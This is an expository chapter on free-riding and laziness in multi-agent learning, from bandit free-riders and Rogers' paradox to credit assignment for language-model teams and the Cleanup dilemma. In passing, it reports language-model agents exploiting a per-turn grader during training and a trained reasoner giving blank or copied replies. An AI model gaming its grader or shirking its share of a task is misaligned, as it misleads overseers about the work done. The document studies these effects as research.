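The models so far assume that agents see one another's results. In *Strategic experimentation with privately observed payoffs*, Renault, Solan and Vieille (2026) study a game in which two players take turns choosing between a safe and a risky option. Each sees what the other chose but not what it earned, and the two can't talk. The paper shows that hiding results either increases exploration or leaves it unchanged, although one might expect it to discourage exploration further.

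Suppose trying an option costs 1 and, if the option is good, pays 4 half of the time. Both agents start out thinking the option has a 50% chance of being good, and each values income in the next round half as much as income now. If results are visible and the first agent tries and fails, both lower that probability to 33%. Exploration then ends, because an agent needs a probability of at least 40% to continue. A planner would continue down to 31%, so it would want a second try. If the first agent's failure is hidden, the second agent still thinks the probability is 50% and tries the option, which brings the pair to the efficient number of two tries.

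That outcome is partly luck, because it depends on the starting belief. At a starting belief of 46%, the planner would want only one try, but two agents who can't see each other's results would still make two.

An agent can also mislead a partner who sees its choices but not its results. An agent that has succeeded will keep choosing the risky option, so an agent that has failed can keep choosing it too, hoping its partner will infer a success and explore. The bluffing agent has to take the risk again, but it may learn from both that try and its partner's. In equilibrium, each agent allows for the other bluffing, and if the option is bad, exploration always stops eventually.

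Renault and colleagues prove that every Nash equilibrium of this game has at least as many tries as there would be if results were visible. They also prove that the number of tries lies between two fewer than the efficient number and twice the efficient number. This stronger result requires that agents don't randomise, start with beliefs above the lone agent's threshold, and treat a peer's return to the safe option as evidence that its earlier tries failed. For some starting beliefs, no equilibrium meets these conditions, particularly when the agents are very patient.

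The ban on talking matters for language-model agents, which can normally send each other messages. *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs* (Heidhues et al., 2015) studies a similar game with communication. When results were public, exploration ended at the lone agent's threshold even if a mediator helped the players coordinate. When results were private, players who could exchange only simple, unverifiable messages could reach the efficient outcome, as long as they started out optimistic enough and the chance of success on each try wasn't too high. Designers might therefore keep agents searching longer by giving them a log that shows activity but not findings, though each agent would also learn less from its peers' work.

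### What a free-rider gains against standard learning algorithms

Many artificial learners don't compute equilibria. They follow a fixed rule for balancing exploration against using what they already know. Jung, Kannan and Lutz (2020), in *Quantifying the Burden of Exploration and the Unfairness of Free Riding*, asked how much one agent can gain by watching another that follows such a rule. They measured performance by regret, the expected reward an agent loses by not choosing the best option every time. If μ* is the average reward of the best option and $r^t$ is the agent's reward in round t, its regret after T rounds is

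$$R^T = T\mu^* - \sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}[r^t].$$

An agent on its own can never completely stop checking options that look worse, because early bad luck may have misled it. A well-known rule called UCB (upper confidence bound) handles this by adding a bonus to each option's average reward so far, with larger bonuses for options tried less often. The agent then picks the option with the highest total. Its regret grows in proportion to the logarithm of the number of rounds, and no rule that performs reliably across all such problems can achieve slower growth for a lone learner.

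Jung and colleagues show that a free-rider's regret can stay below a constant, however long it plays. One way is for the free-rider to use the explorer's data. This requires that, with high probability, the explorer has tried every option at least γ ln t times by round t, where γ exceeds 2 ln 2/Δ² and Δ is the gap in average reward between the best option and the runner-up. With a gap of 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1, the explorer needs about 1,900 tries of each option by round one million. Smaller gaps require more tries. The free-rider computes the averages from the explorer's results and runs extra trials itself only if the explorer has fallen short.

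A free-rider can also do without its peer's results and pick whatever the peer has picked most often. This keeps the free-rider's expected regret below a fixed limit if the peer's actual losses are very likely to be a vanishing share of the rounds, which is true of UCB under standard settings. Low expected regret for the peer isn't enough. Jung and colleagues construct a peer that occasionally picks an apparently bad option for a long stretch, with each stretch longer but less likely than the last. The peer's expected regret still grows only logarithmically, but the free-rider's now grows logarithmically too, because the later stretches do more damage.

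Copying becomes much harder when agents want different things. If one battery company needs cells for cold climates and another needs cheap ones, the best material for one may be poor for the other. Jung and colleagues model this by giving each agent its own weights on an option's features. A free-rider can still keep its regret bounded if it knows its peers' weights and sees their results, provided that its own weights are a combination of theirs and the peers explore enough. If it lacks either the weights or the results, its regret may have to grow logarithmically, as it would if it explored alone. Agents with varied tasks thus have more reason to explore for themselves.

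The saving is modest over long periods because a lone learner's regret grows only logarithmically, doubling between round 1,000 and round 1,000,000. The explorer loses nothing, since it ignores its peers and would have explored anyway. Jung and colleagues therefore measure the incentive to free-ride but do not model what happens when every agent does it.

### How copying undermines the search it depends on

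The anthropologist Alan Rogers addressed that question with a model of evolution in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?* (1988). In the model, some members of a population learn for themselves, at some loss of fitness, and others copy. The world sometimes changes, so a copied answer may be out of date. Knowledge of the quirk in Wilson's payment service would go out of date in the same way if the company updated its software.

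The course notes *Does Culture Evolve?* give numbers for the model. Everyone has a baseline payoff of 1, and correct behaviour adds another 1. Searching always finds the correct behaviour but costs 0.9, so a searcher ends up with 1.1. Copying is free, but the world has an 80% chance of changing between generations. If a share q of the population copies, a copier's expected payoff is

$$1 + \frac{0.2\,(1-q)}{1-0.2q}.$$

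| Share who copy | Copier's payoff | Searcher's payoff | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 1.20 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 28% | 1.15 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| 56% | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 90% | 1.02 | 1.10 | 1.03 |

Copying has a high payoff while it is rare, because most of the people a copier might imitate have searched for themselves. As it spreads, copiers increasingly copy other copiers, whose answers may be several changes out of date. The population settles at about 56% copying, where both strategies have the same payoff. The average payoff there is 1.10, the same as if nobody could copy. This is known as Rogers' paradox. Copying spreads because it benefits the individual, and it keeps spreading until the population gains nothing from it. The group would do best with about 28% copying, but at that point a searcher would still gain by switching to copying.

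The paradox depends on members that always search or always copy. Enquist and colleagues showed in 2007 that more flexible strategies, such as copying first and searching only when the copied answer is poor, outcompete both pure types and raise the average payoff. This requires a member to recognize a poor answer, which is easy when a piece of code fails to run but much harder when the answer is a plausible figure for the capacity of a battery material.

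In 1980 the economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz made a related argument about financial markets. Traders who pay for research trade on what they learn, which moves prices. If prices revealed everything these traders knew, anyone could get the information from prices for free, and nobody would pay for research. But if nobody did research, prices would contain no information, and someone could profit by doing some. So a market has no equilibrium if information is costly and prices reveal all of it. Grossman and Stiglitz concluded that prices must be noisy enough for informed traders to earn back what they spent.

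The battery agents' position is less extreme than the traders'. A trader's research loses its value once others know it, but a finding about a battery material can be just as useful to the agent that made it after the others have read it. That is why selfish agents in the sampling model still gathered 60 measurements with perfect sharing. If the four companies were racing to patent the same material, each finding would be worth less to its discoverer once it appeared in the report, and their agents would be much more like Grossman and Stiglitz's traders.

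## Why do agents trained on one team reward become lazy?

Each agent in the models so far had its own payoff, and it held back because it alone bore the burden of effort that benefited the others. A team reward removes this conflict of interest. Every agent receives the same reward after each attempt, so whatever is better for one is better for all, and an agent gains nothing for itself by holding back. Some agents still stop contributing. In *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017) described two-agent teams in which only one agent was active, and called this the "lazy agent" problem. They gave a two-part explanation based on how the agents learn.

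### How a shared reward can teach idleness

A reinforcement learner judges an action by comparing the rewards that follow it with the rewards that follow the alternatives. Suppose each of n battery agents searches or idles at random with equal probability while it is still learning, and each search adds one new fact, worth 1, to the team reward. Its teammates' choices, which it can't see, also change the reward, with a variance of (n − 1)/4. The agent needs about 2(n − 1) trials of each action before the average reward after searching exceeds the average after idling by two standard errors, which is 6 trials of each in a team of four and 198 in a team of a hundred.

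Until then, the agent can easily draw the wrong conclusion. If it idled while three teammates found facts, it received a reward of 3, so idling looks like a good move. Sunehag and colleagues call this a spurious reward. Such errors cancel out on average, so by themselves they make learning slow and erratic without favouring idleness. They matter most when an agent becomes idle early on, or when something else in training favours idleness, because the signal that should correct it is weak.

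The other mechanism works even when the signal is perfectly clear. Sunehag and colleagues illustrate it with a two-player football team that earns a reward for each goal. If the better player scores with 40% of its shots and the worse player with 10%, the team loses an average of 0.3 goals each time the worse player takes a shot its teammate could have taken. The worse player therefore learns not to shoot. That is correct given its present skill, but it never gets the practice that might have made it a good scorer, and the team never finds out how well it could play with two good scorers. Measuring each player's contribution more accurately wouldn't help, because the worse player's shots really did lower the score.

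### The first experiments

Sunehag and colleagues at DeepMind trained pairs of agents in small mazes where each agent could see only two squares to either side and four ahead. In one task, Fetch, the agents collected objects at one end of the maze and carried them to the other. The team earned 3 points for a pick-up and 5 for a delivery, and did best when one agent collected while the other delivered. The researchers compared nine designs on seven tasks, training each design ten times per task for 50,000 episodes.

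The two simplest designs did poorly. One treated the pair as a single learner that chose both agents' moves. It produced one active agent and one lazy one, because the second agent's exploration hindered the first. The other design trained each agent separately on the team reward, which exposed both to spurious rewards.

The researchers' own design, value decomposition, learns to split the team's expected future reward, Q, into one part per agent:

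$$Q \approx \tilde{Q}_1(h^1, a^1) + \tilde{Q}_2(h^2, a^2).$$

Here $h^i$ is what agent i has seen and done so far, and $a^i$ is its next action. Training adjusts the parts until their sum predicts the team reward. Agent 1's part can't predict a delivery that agent 2 makes out of agent 1's sight, so agent 2's part has to account for it. In Fetch, each part rose shortly before its own agent made a delivery, although the reward never indicated which agent had made the delivery.

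Value decomposition clearly outperformed both simple designs, but it did not always prevent laziness. When Fetch was set in a maze with one narrow corridor, one of two agents with separate networks still became lazy. The pair learned the task perfectly once both agents used the same network and each received a label identifying it. Sharing a network probably helps because whatever one agent learns by exploring is immediately available to the other, so neither can fall far behind.

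A low count of useful actions isn't enough to diagnose laziness. In Checkers, another task, one agent earned the team 10 points for each apple it ate and the other earned only 1, so the second agent served the team best by clearing lemons and leaving the apples to the first.

Pina, De Silva and Artaud (2023), in *Discovering Causality for Efficient Cooperation in Multi-Agent Environments*, studied the problem in teams of four agents hunting two prey on a grid. Each capture took at least two agents, but all four received 5 points for it. The researchers changed this by giving an agent credit for a capture only if it had seen a prey just before. They report that this improved both the teams' performance and the individual agents' behaviour. The rule is crude, however, because an agent that stands nearby and watches still gets the reward, while one that drives the prey towards its teammates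 and then loses sight of it gets nothing.

### Rewarding an agent for what it added

A more exact approach is to ask what the team would have earned without the agent. The difference reward, an idea that Wolpert and Tumer developed in the early 2000s, is

$$D_i = R(a_i, a_{-i}) - R(c_i, a_{-i}),$$

where R is the team reward, $a_i$ is what agent i did, $a_{-i}$ is what everyone else did, and $c_i$ is a default action such as doing nothing.

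Suppose agents A, B and C search for facts about a battery material, and the team reward is the number of different facts they find. A and B both discover that the material is toxic, and C discovers its melting point.

| Agent | Fact found | Team reward | Difference reward | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Toxicity | 2 | 2 − 2 = 0 | 0.5 |
| B | Toxicity | 2 | 2 − 2 = 0 | 0.5 |
| C | Melting point | 2 | 2 − 1 = 1 | 1 |

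If C had done nothing, it would still have received a team reward of 1, but its difference reward would have been 0. The Shapley value, explained below, is another measure of credit.

The difference reward leaves the agent's best action unchanged but reduces the noise. If A had found a third fact instead of repeating B's, the team reward would have risen from 2 to 3 and A's difference reward from 0 to 1, a gain of 1 under either reward. In the earlier example with a hundred agents, the difference reward is 1 after every search and 0 after every idle turn, whatever the teammates do, so one trial of each is enough instead of 198. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) prove in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* that subtracting a quantity that doesn't depend on the agent's own action leaves the expected training update unchanged. Subtracting it reduces the noise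 only if the quantity is a good enough estimate of what the team would have earned anyway.

The zeros for A and B mean that the team could do without either one, but not without both. If both stopped searching, the team would lose the toxicity finding, and each agent's reward for going back to work would rise to 1. Agents that learn at the same time could therefore alternate between duplicating a job and leaving it undone, much as the volunteers did in the single-search problem.

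### Cheaper estimates and fairer shares

Computing a difference reward takes an extra simulation for each agent. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, also point out that it can be hard to choose the default action. Their method, COMA, replaces the simulations with a critic, a second network that learns to predict the team's future reward for any combination of actions. The developers need the critic only during training. An agent's credit is the predicted reward for what it did, minus the average prediction over everything it might have done, with its teammates' actions held fixed:

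$$A_i = Q(a_i, a_{-i}) - \sum_{a'} \pi_i(a')\, Q(a', a_{-i}).$$

Here $\pi_i(a')$ is the probability that agent i would choose action a′. Suppose A is equally likely to look up the toxicity, for a team reward of 2, or find a third fact, for a team reward of 3. The average is 2.5, so repeating B's work earns A −0.5 and finding the new fact earns +0.5. This works only if the critic has learned that two copies of a fact are worth no more than one. With four agents and ten actions each, it has 10,000 combinations to learn about.

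Value decomposition needs no such combinations, but it handles duplicated work poorly for the same reason. If A finds the toxicity result with probability p, then B's search for it adds 1 − p on average, and B's part of the sum will settle near that value. It correctly shrinks as A becomes more reliable. But a sum of separate parts can't represent that one of the two searches is enough. Unless B can see what A found, B gets the same credit whether A fails and B's search is essential or A succeeds and B's search is useless.

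The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, averages the value an agent adds over all the orders in which the agents could join the team. A adds the toxicity finding only when it joins before B, which happens in half of the orders, so its value is 0.5. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) lists the properties that make this appealing as a fair division: interchangeable agents receive equal credit, agents that add nothing receive none, and the credits add up to the total. By contrast, the difference rewards above add up to only 1, although the team found two facts.

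A fair division can still be a bad training signal. Suppose A could look for a third fact instead, with a 40% chance of finding it. If A switched, the team would gain 0.4 on average and A's difference reward would rise from 0 to 0.4, but A's Shapley value would fall from 0.5 to 0.4. An agent trained on its Shapley value alone would therefore keep repeating B's work. Shapley values also take far more computation in large teams, because they require the reward of every possible subset of agents. Three agents have 8 subsets, and a hundred have more than 10³⁰. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* lists as an open question whether even approximations remain practical for teams of about a hundred or more.

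| Method | What it estimates | Main cost | Weakness when two agents find the same fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference reward | Team reward lost if the agent had taken a default action | One extra simulation per agent | Gives both agents zero, though the team needs one of them |
| Value decomposition | The agent's part of a sum that predicts the team reward | Training the parts together | Can't represent that one search is enough |
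| COMA | How much better the action was than the agent's average choice | Training a critic on joint actions | Fails if the critic hasn't learned that the second copy is worthless |
| Shapley value | The agent's average added value over all joining orders | The reward of every subset of agents | Pays for duplication |

### A planner and a reasoner

Language models trained as a team can become lazy too. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (November 2025) examined ReMA, an earlier system in which two agents take turns on a maths problem. A planner breaks the problem up and monitors progress, and a reasoner does the calculations. Both run on the same network with different prompts. Only the final answer earns a reward. As in the s3 system, training compares several attempts at each problem and gives every turn in an attempt the same credit.

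In one example, the agents had to count the arrangements of the letters in "ELLIPSE". The planner worked out the whole answer itself, but overlooked the second E and got 2,520 instead of 1,260. The reasoner replied with a blank, then repeated 2,520 when the planner declared the problem finished.

To measure laziness across many problems, the researchers estimated each turn's influence by blocking the model's attention to that turn alone and recording how much the model's predictions for the next turn changed. They compared the agents before training, after training, and after training with new prompts. The new prompts told the reasoner never to give an empty or trivial reply and told the planner to leave the final calculation to the reasoner.

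| Condition | Reasoner's influence | Accuracy on MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | Substantial | 75.0% |
| Trained on the team reward | Far below the planner's | 74.4% |
| Trained, with new prompts | Closer to the planner's, but weaker than before training | 75.6% |
| Trained with the paper's remedy | Grew during training, as did the planner's | 78.4% |

The evidence that the reasoner became less active is stronger than the evidence that this made the team worse. Its blank and copied replies are hard to explain except as laziness, although low influence alone is weaker evidence, since a correct calculation that the planner fully expected may also change little. The fall in accuracy from 75.0% to 74.4% is a difference of three problems out of 500. Li and colleagues trained a similar pair from the same 7-billion-parameter model on a team reward, and its accuracy rose from 74.4% to 75.4%.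 Averaged over seven maths benchmarks, the planner and reasoner also improved with training, but they still did worse than a single agent trained alone.

| Model size (parameters) | One agent, trained | Two agents, untrained | Two agents, team reward | Two agents, with remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 45.7% | 30.6% | 42.6% | 48.1% |
| 7 billion | 55.1% | 50.2% | 52.0% | 58.4% |
| 14 billion | 58.1% | 55.4% | 57.2% | 62.5% |

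### Why training favoured blank replies

The paper traces the laziness to the loss function, which divides each attempt's effect on training by its number of turns so that long attempts don't dominate. If two successful attempts begin identically and then diverge, with one ending after two turns and the other after six, each turn of the short attempt has a weight of 1/2 and each turn of the long one 1/6. The choice that led to the short attempt gets three times the reinforcement. Blank replies can shorten the discussion, so this weighting can favor them. In the first 20 steps of training, attempts with blank or copied replies had fewer turns.

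This explanation is incomplete. The paper states that training also penalises short failures less than long ones, but its formula implies the opposite, because dividing by a smaller number makes each turn's penalty larger. The division therefore favours short successes and long failures, so its overall effect depends on how common each is.

The football mechanism may also apply here. Laban and colleagues, whom the paper cites, found that language models do worse when they receive a task piece by piece, probably because they commit too early. An active reasoner might therefore lower the team's score by sticking to its early mistakes. To test this, the researchers changed the trained reasoner's prompt so that it could discard its earlier replies, and the team's scores rose by about 8% on two benchmarks. Li and colleagues also found that in some pairings, the agent that writes the final answer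 did better alone than with its partner.

The researchers addressed several of these problems with three changes. They removed the division by the number of turns. They gave each turn extra credit for its influence on the next one, averaged over similar turns in other attempts so that the exact wording mattered less. Finally, they trained the reasoner to produce a restart marker that discards its earlier replies, with a bonus if discarding them made a correct final answer more likely or a wrong one less likely.

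With all three changes, the pair outscored the single agent by 2.4 to 4.4 percentage points, and the lead grew with model size. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, the 7-billion-parameter pair scored 52.3%. Its score fell to 47.9% when the researchers kept the division, 45.3% when they dropped the credit for influence, and 50.6% when they dropped restarts. Correcting the loss function therefore helped, but it was not enough on its own. We can't tell from these accuracy scores which change made the reasoner active again. The researchers also tried having a separate model grade every turn, but training collapsed after about 30 steps, which they attribute to the agents exploiting the grader.

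This pair became lazy even though its agents shared one network and had distinct roles, the combination that had worked in the one-corridor maze. A language model's behaviour depends heavily on its prompt, so one network can apparently learn to work hard in one role and do nothing in another.

### Credit in longer chains of agents

In a language-model team, finding out what would have happened without an agent can be as simple as deleting its message and rerunning the rest. Li and colleagues did this with a Thinker, which writes reasoning, and a Solver, which reads it and answers. The Thinker's raw credit is the pair's reward minus the reward the Solver gets alone, so the Thinker gets no credit for help the Solver didn't need. On MATH500, all four models tested scored 1.0 to 2.2 points higher when trained with this credit than with the team reward. Results on other benchmarks were mixed.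 On AMC23, another maths benchmark, the 7-billion-parameter pair scored 45.0% with the new credit and 57.5% with the team reward. Each figure comes from a single run, and the new method used more computation. Even after training with the new credit, removing the Thinker lowered that pair's MATH500 score by only 1.6 points.

*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) applies a similar method to a planner that sends out workers to search for information. The paper presents its credit as an approximation of the Shapley value, but the calculation removes one worker at a time, so two workers who found the same fact would each get zero instead of half the credit. After training, 13.0% of the workers had positive credit, 4.4% had negative credit, and the remaining 82.6% had none. Some of the workers with no credit may have been idle, but others may have found something useful that another worker also found.

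*The Trace Is the State* (2026) describes a more general version, which restarts a team from any point in its transcript and tries a different message.

The rerun is exact because the transcript contains everything the later agents will see, whereas a robot team would have to reset the physical world. However, the method requires many evaluations. With 12 attempts, four agents and four reruns per agent, a developer would need 192 evaluations on top of the original 12. Other methods use a language model to assign credit. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey, describes one in which a model reads the whole conversation and assesses each agent's contribution, and another in which a model writes a program to compute the credit.

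Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *COSAC*, avoid the extra evaluations for teams whose members act in a fixed order. They define an agent's credit as the change in the team's expected reward when it acts:

$$A_k = \mathbb{E}[R \mid a_1,\dots,a_k] - \mathbb{E}[R \mid a_1,\dots,a_{k-1}].$$

COSAC fits a simple statistical model that predicts the team reward from the agents' actions. It then samples what later agents might do and scores those continuations with the model, so each agent gets credit both for its own work and for its effect on the agents after it.

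Acting in order helps with duplicated work. If A reports the toxicity result first, the expected reward rises and A gets the credit. B can see A's report, so B gets no credit for repeating it, or negative credit if B could have found a new fact. But this works only if the fitted model recognises duplicates, and COSAC's basic version may not, because it adds up a separate term for each agent, as value decomposition does. Deshmukh and colleagues tested this weakness with a game in which two agents win only if their choices match in a certain way. The basic version lost more reward during learning than training on a plain team reward did (0.144 against 0.104 on a normalised scale). Adding terms for pairs of actions reduced the loss to 0.084.

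In simpler simulated games, COSAC's benefit depended on team size. A plain team reward did slightly better with two agents, the methods were about equal with four, and COSAC lost 18% less reward with ten. This pattern would fit the explanation that teammates' actions obscure each agent's own effect on the reward. It also suggests that this problem is not the main reason for laziness in a team of two, such as the planner and reasoner.

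Deshmukh and colleagues then trained teams of four small language models. On ten science questions where the team had to agree on the right answer, COSAC lost 17% less reward during training than the best competing method. On ten programming tasks, with a planner, an implementer, a reviewer and a finaliser, it lost 61% less than training on the team reward did. One task accounted for 81% of that gain, and without it the reduction was 24%. In 22 of 30 paired runs, both methods reached the same final reward, so COSAC mostly helped the teams learn faster. The researchers measured how fast the teams learned and how accurately credit was assigned, which is only indirect evidence about laziness.

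### Is "free-riding" the right word?

Li and colleagues call the problem free-riding, but effort carried no private penalty for the agents in these experiments. Difference rewards can improve learning without changing which action is best for the agent, so they are not fixing a problem with incentives. The football team is more like the chain-checking group stuck at 20 samples than the group that pools its samples, because each player's behaviour is the best response to the other's, and both would be better off if they could change together.

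ReMA's division by the number of turns applies to the whole attempt, so the reasoner gains no advantage over the planner by staying silent, even though the division slightly resembles a penalty on effort.

A token penalty on each agent's own output could set an agent's interest against the team's. Suppose success is worth 1 and the length penalty from the earlier example deducts 0.1 from an agent's reward for a 10,000-token search. The search raises the team's chance of success by 20 percentage points. If every agent receives the full team reward, the searcher gains 0.2 and loses 0.1, so it searches, which is what a developer who wants one good answer would prefer. If four agents split the reward equally, the searcher gains only 0.05 and does better by skipping the search, even though searching would give the team a net gain of 0.1. Skipping the search is then free-riding in the strict sense,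 and agents with entirely separate rewards can have the same incentive.

Giving every agent the full reward doesn't always solve the problem, because the wrong agent may end up doing the work. Suppose each agent receives 1 if the team succeeds and loses 0.1 for every 10,000 tokens it uses. The planner could settle a question in 10,000 tokens, the reasoner would need 30,000, and settling it raises the chance of success by 50 percentage points. If the planner leaves the question open, the reasoner still gains by answering it, because its expected reward rises by 0.5 and its penalty is only 0.3. The planner avoids a penalty of 0.1, but the team uses three times as many tokens. Penalizing every agent for the whole team's tokens, as the s3 system did after successful attempts, removes this incentive, because the planner would then lose 0.3 by waiting and only 0.1 by doing the work itself.

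Developers could also find out why an agent is idle by moving the token charge from the individual agent to the team. An agent that was leaving work to a less efficient teammate should then start contributing, but one that never learned to contribute would have no new reason to start.

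## Do reinforcement learners with separate rewards learn to free-ride?

When each agent earns its own reward, helping the others can leave an agent worse off. Researchers often use a small video game called Cleanup to study how reinforcement learners behave in this situation. In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) put five agents on a grid with an orchard and a separate river. An agent earns 1 point for each apple it eats and nothing for cleaning. On each step, a new piece of waste appears in the river with a probability of 50%, until waste covers 40% of the river. Apples grow more slowly as the river gets dirtier, and they stop growing when waste reaches that 40% limit. Every game starts with the river too dirty for apples to grow, so no agent can eat until at least one has cleaned.

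An agent isn't penalized for cleaning the river, but it can't harvest apples in the orchard while it cleans. The clean river is a public good because any agent can eat the apples that grow as a result.

Hughes and colleagues checked that the game creates a conflict of interest by removing some agents' ability to clean and giving the rest a small group reward so that they would cooperate. Agents earned more when everybody cooperated than when nobody did, but an agent earned more by not cleaning when all the others cooperated. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) found the same pattern in human players.

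### How the cleaning stops

Early in training, agents act largely at random, and some happen to clean. Apples appear, and whichever agents are in the orchard earn points immediately. The cleaner earns nothing then, and other agents may eat the apples before it arrives. Learning therefore favours going to the orchard. An agent that leaves the river slows the growth of apples for all five, but it keeps the points for every apple it eats. As more agents do the same, the river fills with waste and the apples run out.

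Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reported a collective reward of 89 for five ordinary learners in Cleanup, against 275 for the agents that Hughes and colleagues had modified. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SocialJax*, reported a return of 0 for ordinary learners in a later version of the game. In that version, apples grow only if at least three agents clean the river, so once cleaning has stopped, an agent that starts again alone gets no apples even for itself. The result is partly a coordination failure, like the one in the chain-checking group that was stuck at 20 samples.

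An agent might also stop cleaning because it never connects its work with apples that appear much later and somewhere else. That would be a failure of learning rather than free-riding. A solo baseline would help tell the two apart, since an agent alone on the map can't leave the cleaning to others. The remedies below also provide some evidence, because they change the agents' incentives and the timing of their rewards.

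### Agents that dislike being ahead

Hughes and colleagues adapted a model of human fairness by the economists Fehr and Schmidt. Each agent has a running score, $e$, in which recent apples count for more than old ones. Instead of learning from its apples alone, agent i learns from

$$u_i = r_i - \frac{\alpha}{N-1}\sum_{j\ne i}\max(e_j-e_i,0) - \frac{\beta}{N-1}\sum_{j\ne i}\max(e_i-e_j,0),$$

where $r_i$ is the reward from apples. The term with α works like envy and penalises an agent for being behind. The term with β works like guilt and penalises it for being ahead. The best value of β was 0.05. At that value, an agent with a running score of 10 loses 0.5 points per step if the other four have scores of 0. It can reduce this penalty by cleaning, which gives the others something to eat.

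Guilt helped agents cooperate in Cleanup. In groups of five guilty agents, two consistently cleaned large amounts of waste and the collective return was high. Envy didn't help, even though agents could give up 1 point to fine another agent 50. Hughes and colleagues argue that this is because a fine doesn't make cleaning any more attractive.

The guilt penalty is zero when no agent is eating, so it can't get agents to start cleaning. Hughes and colleagues argue that it works because agents in Cleanup learn to cooperate early in training, and guilt then keeps them cooperating. They also found that delaying the penalty removed its benefit. This suggests that ordinary learners fail partly because the consequences of neglecting the river arrive too late to learn from.

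The developer builds the penalty into each agent's reward, with no payments between agents, and every agent has to see everyone's running score. Agents with this guilt penalty are also easy to exploit, so it works only if most of the group has it. That is a serious problem when the agents have different owners, because a battery company that gave its own agent the penalty would be helping its competitors whether or not they did the same.

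Jaques and colleagues gave agents a bonus for actions that change what other agents do. The method requires agents to see one another's actions but not one another's rewards. The best version reached a collective reward of 392, while two others reached 190 and 166.

### Agents that learn to pay one another

A harvester could instead pay a cleaner. Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, point out that giving ordinary learners a "give reward" action rarely works well, because a payment affects the recipient's behaviour only after the recipient has learned from it, usually many games later. Their method, LIO, takes this delay into account. Each agent has a policy for acting and a separate incentive function that decides how much to pay the others. Training repeats the following steps:

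1. The agents play a game and receive both apples and payments.
2. Each agent updates its policy using the total.
3. The agents play again with their new policies.
4. Each agent adjusts its incentive function to increase $\hat{R}_i - \alpha G_i$, where $\hat{R}_i$ is its own reward from apples in the second game, $G_i$ is what it paid out in the first, and α sets how much the payments count against it.

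Yang and colleagues tested pairs of agents on maps of 7×7 and 10×10 squares. Ordinary learners learned to clean but then competed for apples. This is better evidence of a conflict of interest than a group that never cleans, because these agents knew how to clean. With LIO, one agent specialised in cleaning while the other ate almost all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. The pair's total reward approached that of a central learner trained to maximise their joint reward.

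However, LIO agents lost almost nothing by giving rewards. In Cleanup, their loss was scaled by an α of 0.0001, so giving 2 points counted as a loss of only 0.0002. Agents with an ordinary "give reward" action lost the full amount, so the comparison favors LIO. Yang and colleagues deducted the full amount from LIO agents in a simpler game, Escape Room, where one agent loses 1 point by pulling a lever so that another can gain 10. Pairs still came close to the best possible total of 9. In Cleanup, a larger α risked stopping agents from giving any rewards before they had learned what those rewards could achieve.

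LIO also requires the agent giving incentives to see what the other agents do. If that agent has to model their learning itself, it must know or estimate their observations and rewards too. Recipients can't refuse an incentive.

The actions that agents rewarded in each other changed during training. Yang and colleagues periodically tested one harvester's incentive function on scripted partners. Up to 35,000 games, the harvester gave much larger rewards for successful cleaning than for firing the cleaning beam and missing. After 40,000 games, it rewarded misses too, probably because its real partner had stopped missing and it no longer needed to distinguish the two. Similarly, an agent that rewards another for searching could end up rewarding useless searches if it stopped checking what they found.

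### Binding contracts

A more basic limitation of voluntary gifts is that they can't change a game's Nash equilibria, as Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) describe in *Get It in Writing*. The paper proposes contracts, which can change the equilibria because the agents commit to payments before they play. In its version of Cleanup, one agent proposes a price of up to 0.2 points for each piece of waste removed, and any agent can veto the proposal. If all accept, the price applies for the whole game. Each time an agent removes a piece of waste, the other agents pay it that price, split equally among them.

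With four agents and a price of 0.2, the cleaner receives 0.2 for each piece it removes, which comes out of the other three agents' rewards at about 0.067 each. A harvester benefits if each piece removed brings it more than 0.067 of an apple.

The researchers also tested contracts in a linear public-goods game with a multiplier of 1.2, which shows how large a payment has to be. With N agents, the private return on each unit invested is 1.2/N. A contract can fine an agent θ for each unit it withholds and give the money to the others. Investing then pays if

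$$\frac{1.2}{N} + \theta > 1.$$

The fine must exceed 0.7 with four agents and 0.85 with eight, but it never has to exceed 1. No agent pays it when all of them invest.

Christoffersen and colleagues prove that contracts can solve any such dilemma if the agents observe the full state of the game, only one agent proposes contracts, and the range of possible contracts is wide enough. Every equilibrium without empty threats then gives the group its highest possible total reward. But the proposer can keep the entire gain by offering the others only what they would earn without a contract. The guarantee fails if several agents can propose contracts, because an early proposer may use its contract to strengthen its position in later bargaining.

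Standard training with contracts did poorly in Cleanup with four and eight agents. An agent can't judge a contract until the group has learned how to play under it, and by then the proposer may have settled on a bad one. Christoffersen and colleagues therefore first had the agents play under random contracts to learn what each was worth, then froze this behaviour and trained them to propose and accept contracts. With this method, groups of two, four and eight did at least as well in Cleanup as a central controller trained to maximise the total reward. The controller is an imperfect benchmark because the number of joint actions it has to consider grows exponentially with the number of agents.

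| Method | Agents in Cleanup | What must be visible | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilt | 5 | Everyone's recent rewards | Each agent that is ahead |
| LIO | 2 | Others' actions, and what they observe and earn if the payer models their learning | The payer, at a ten-thousandth of the payment |
| Contracts | 2, 4 and 8 | How much waste each agent removes | All the other agents, equally |

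The contract also rewards cleaning at the moment it happens, so it makes learning easier as well as changing the incentive. Delaying the payment until the end of the game would help separate these effects, as delaying the guilt penalty did.

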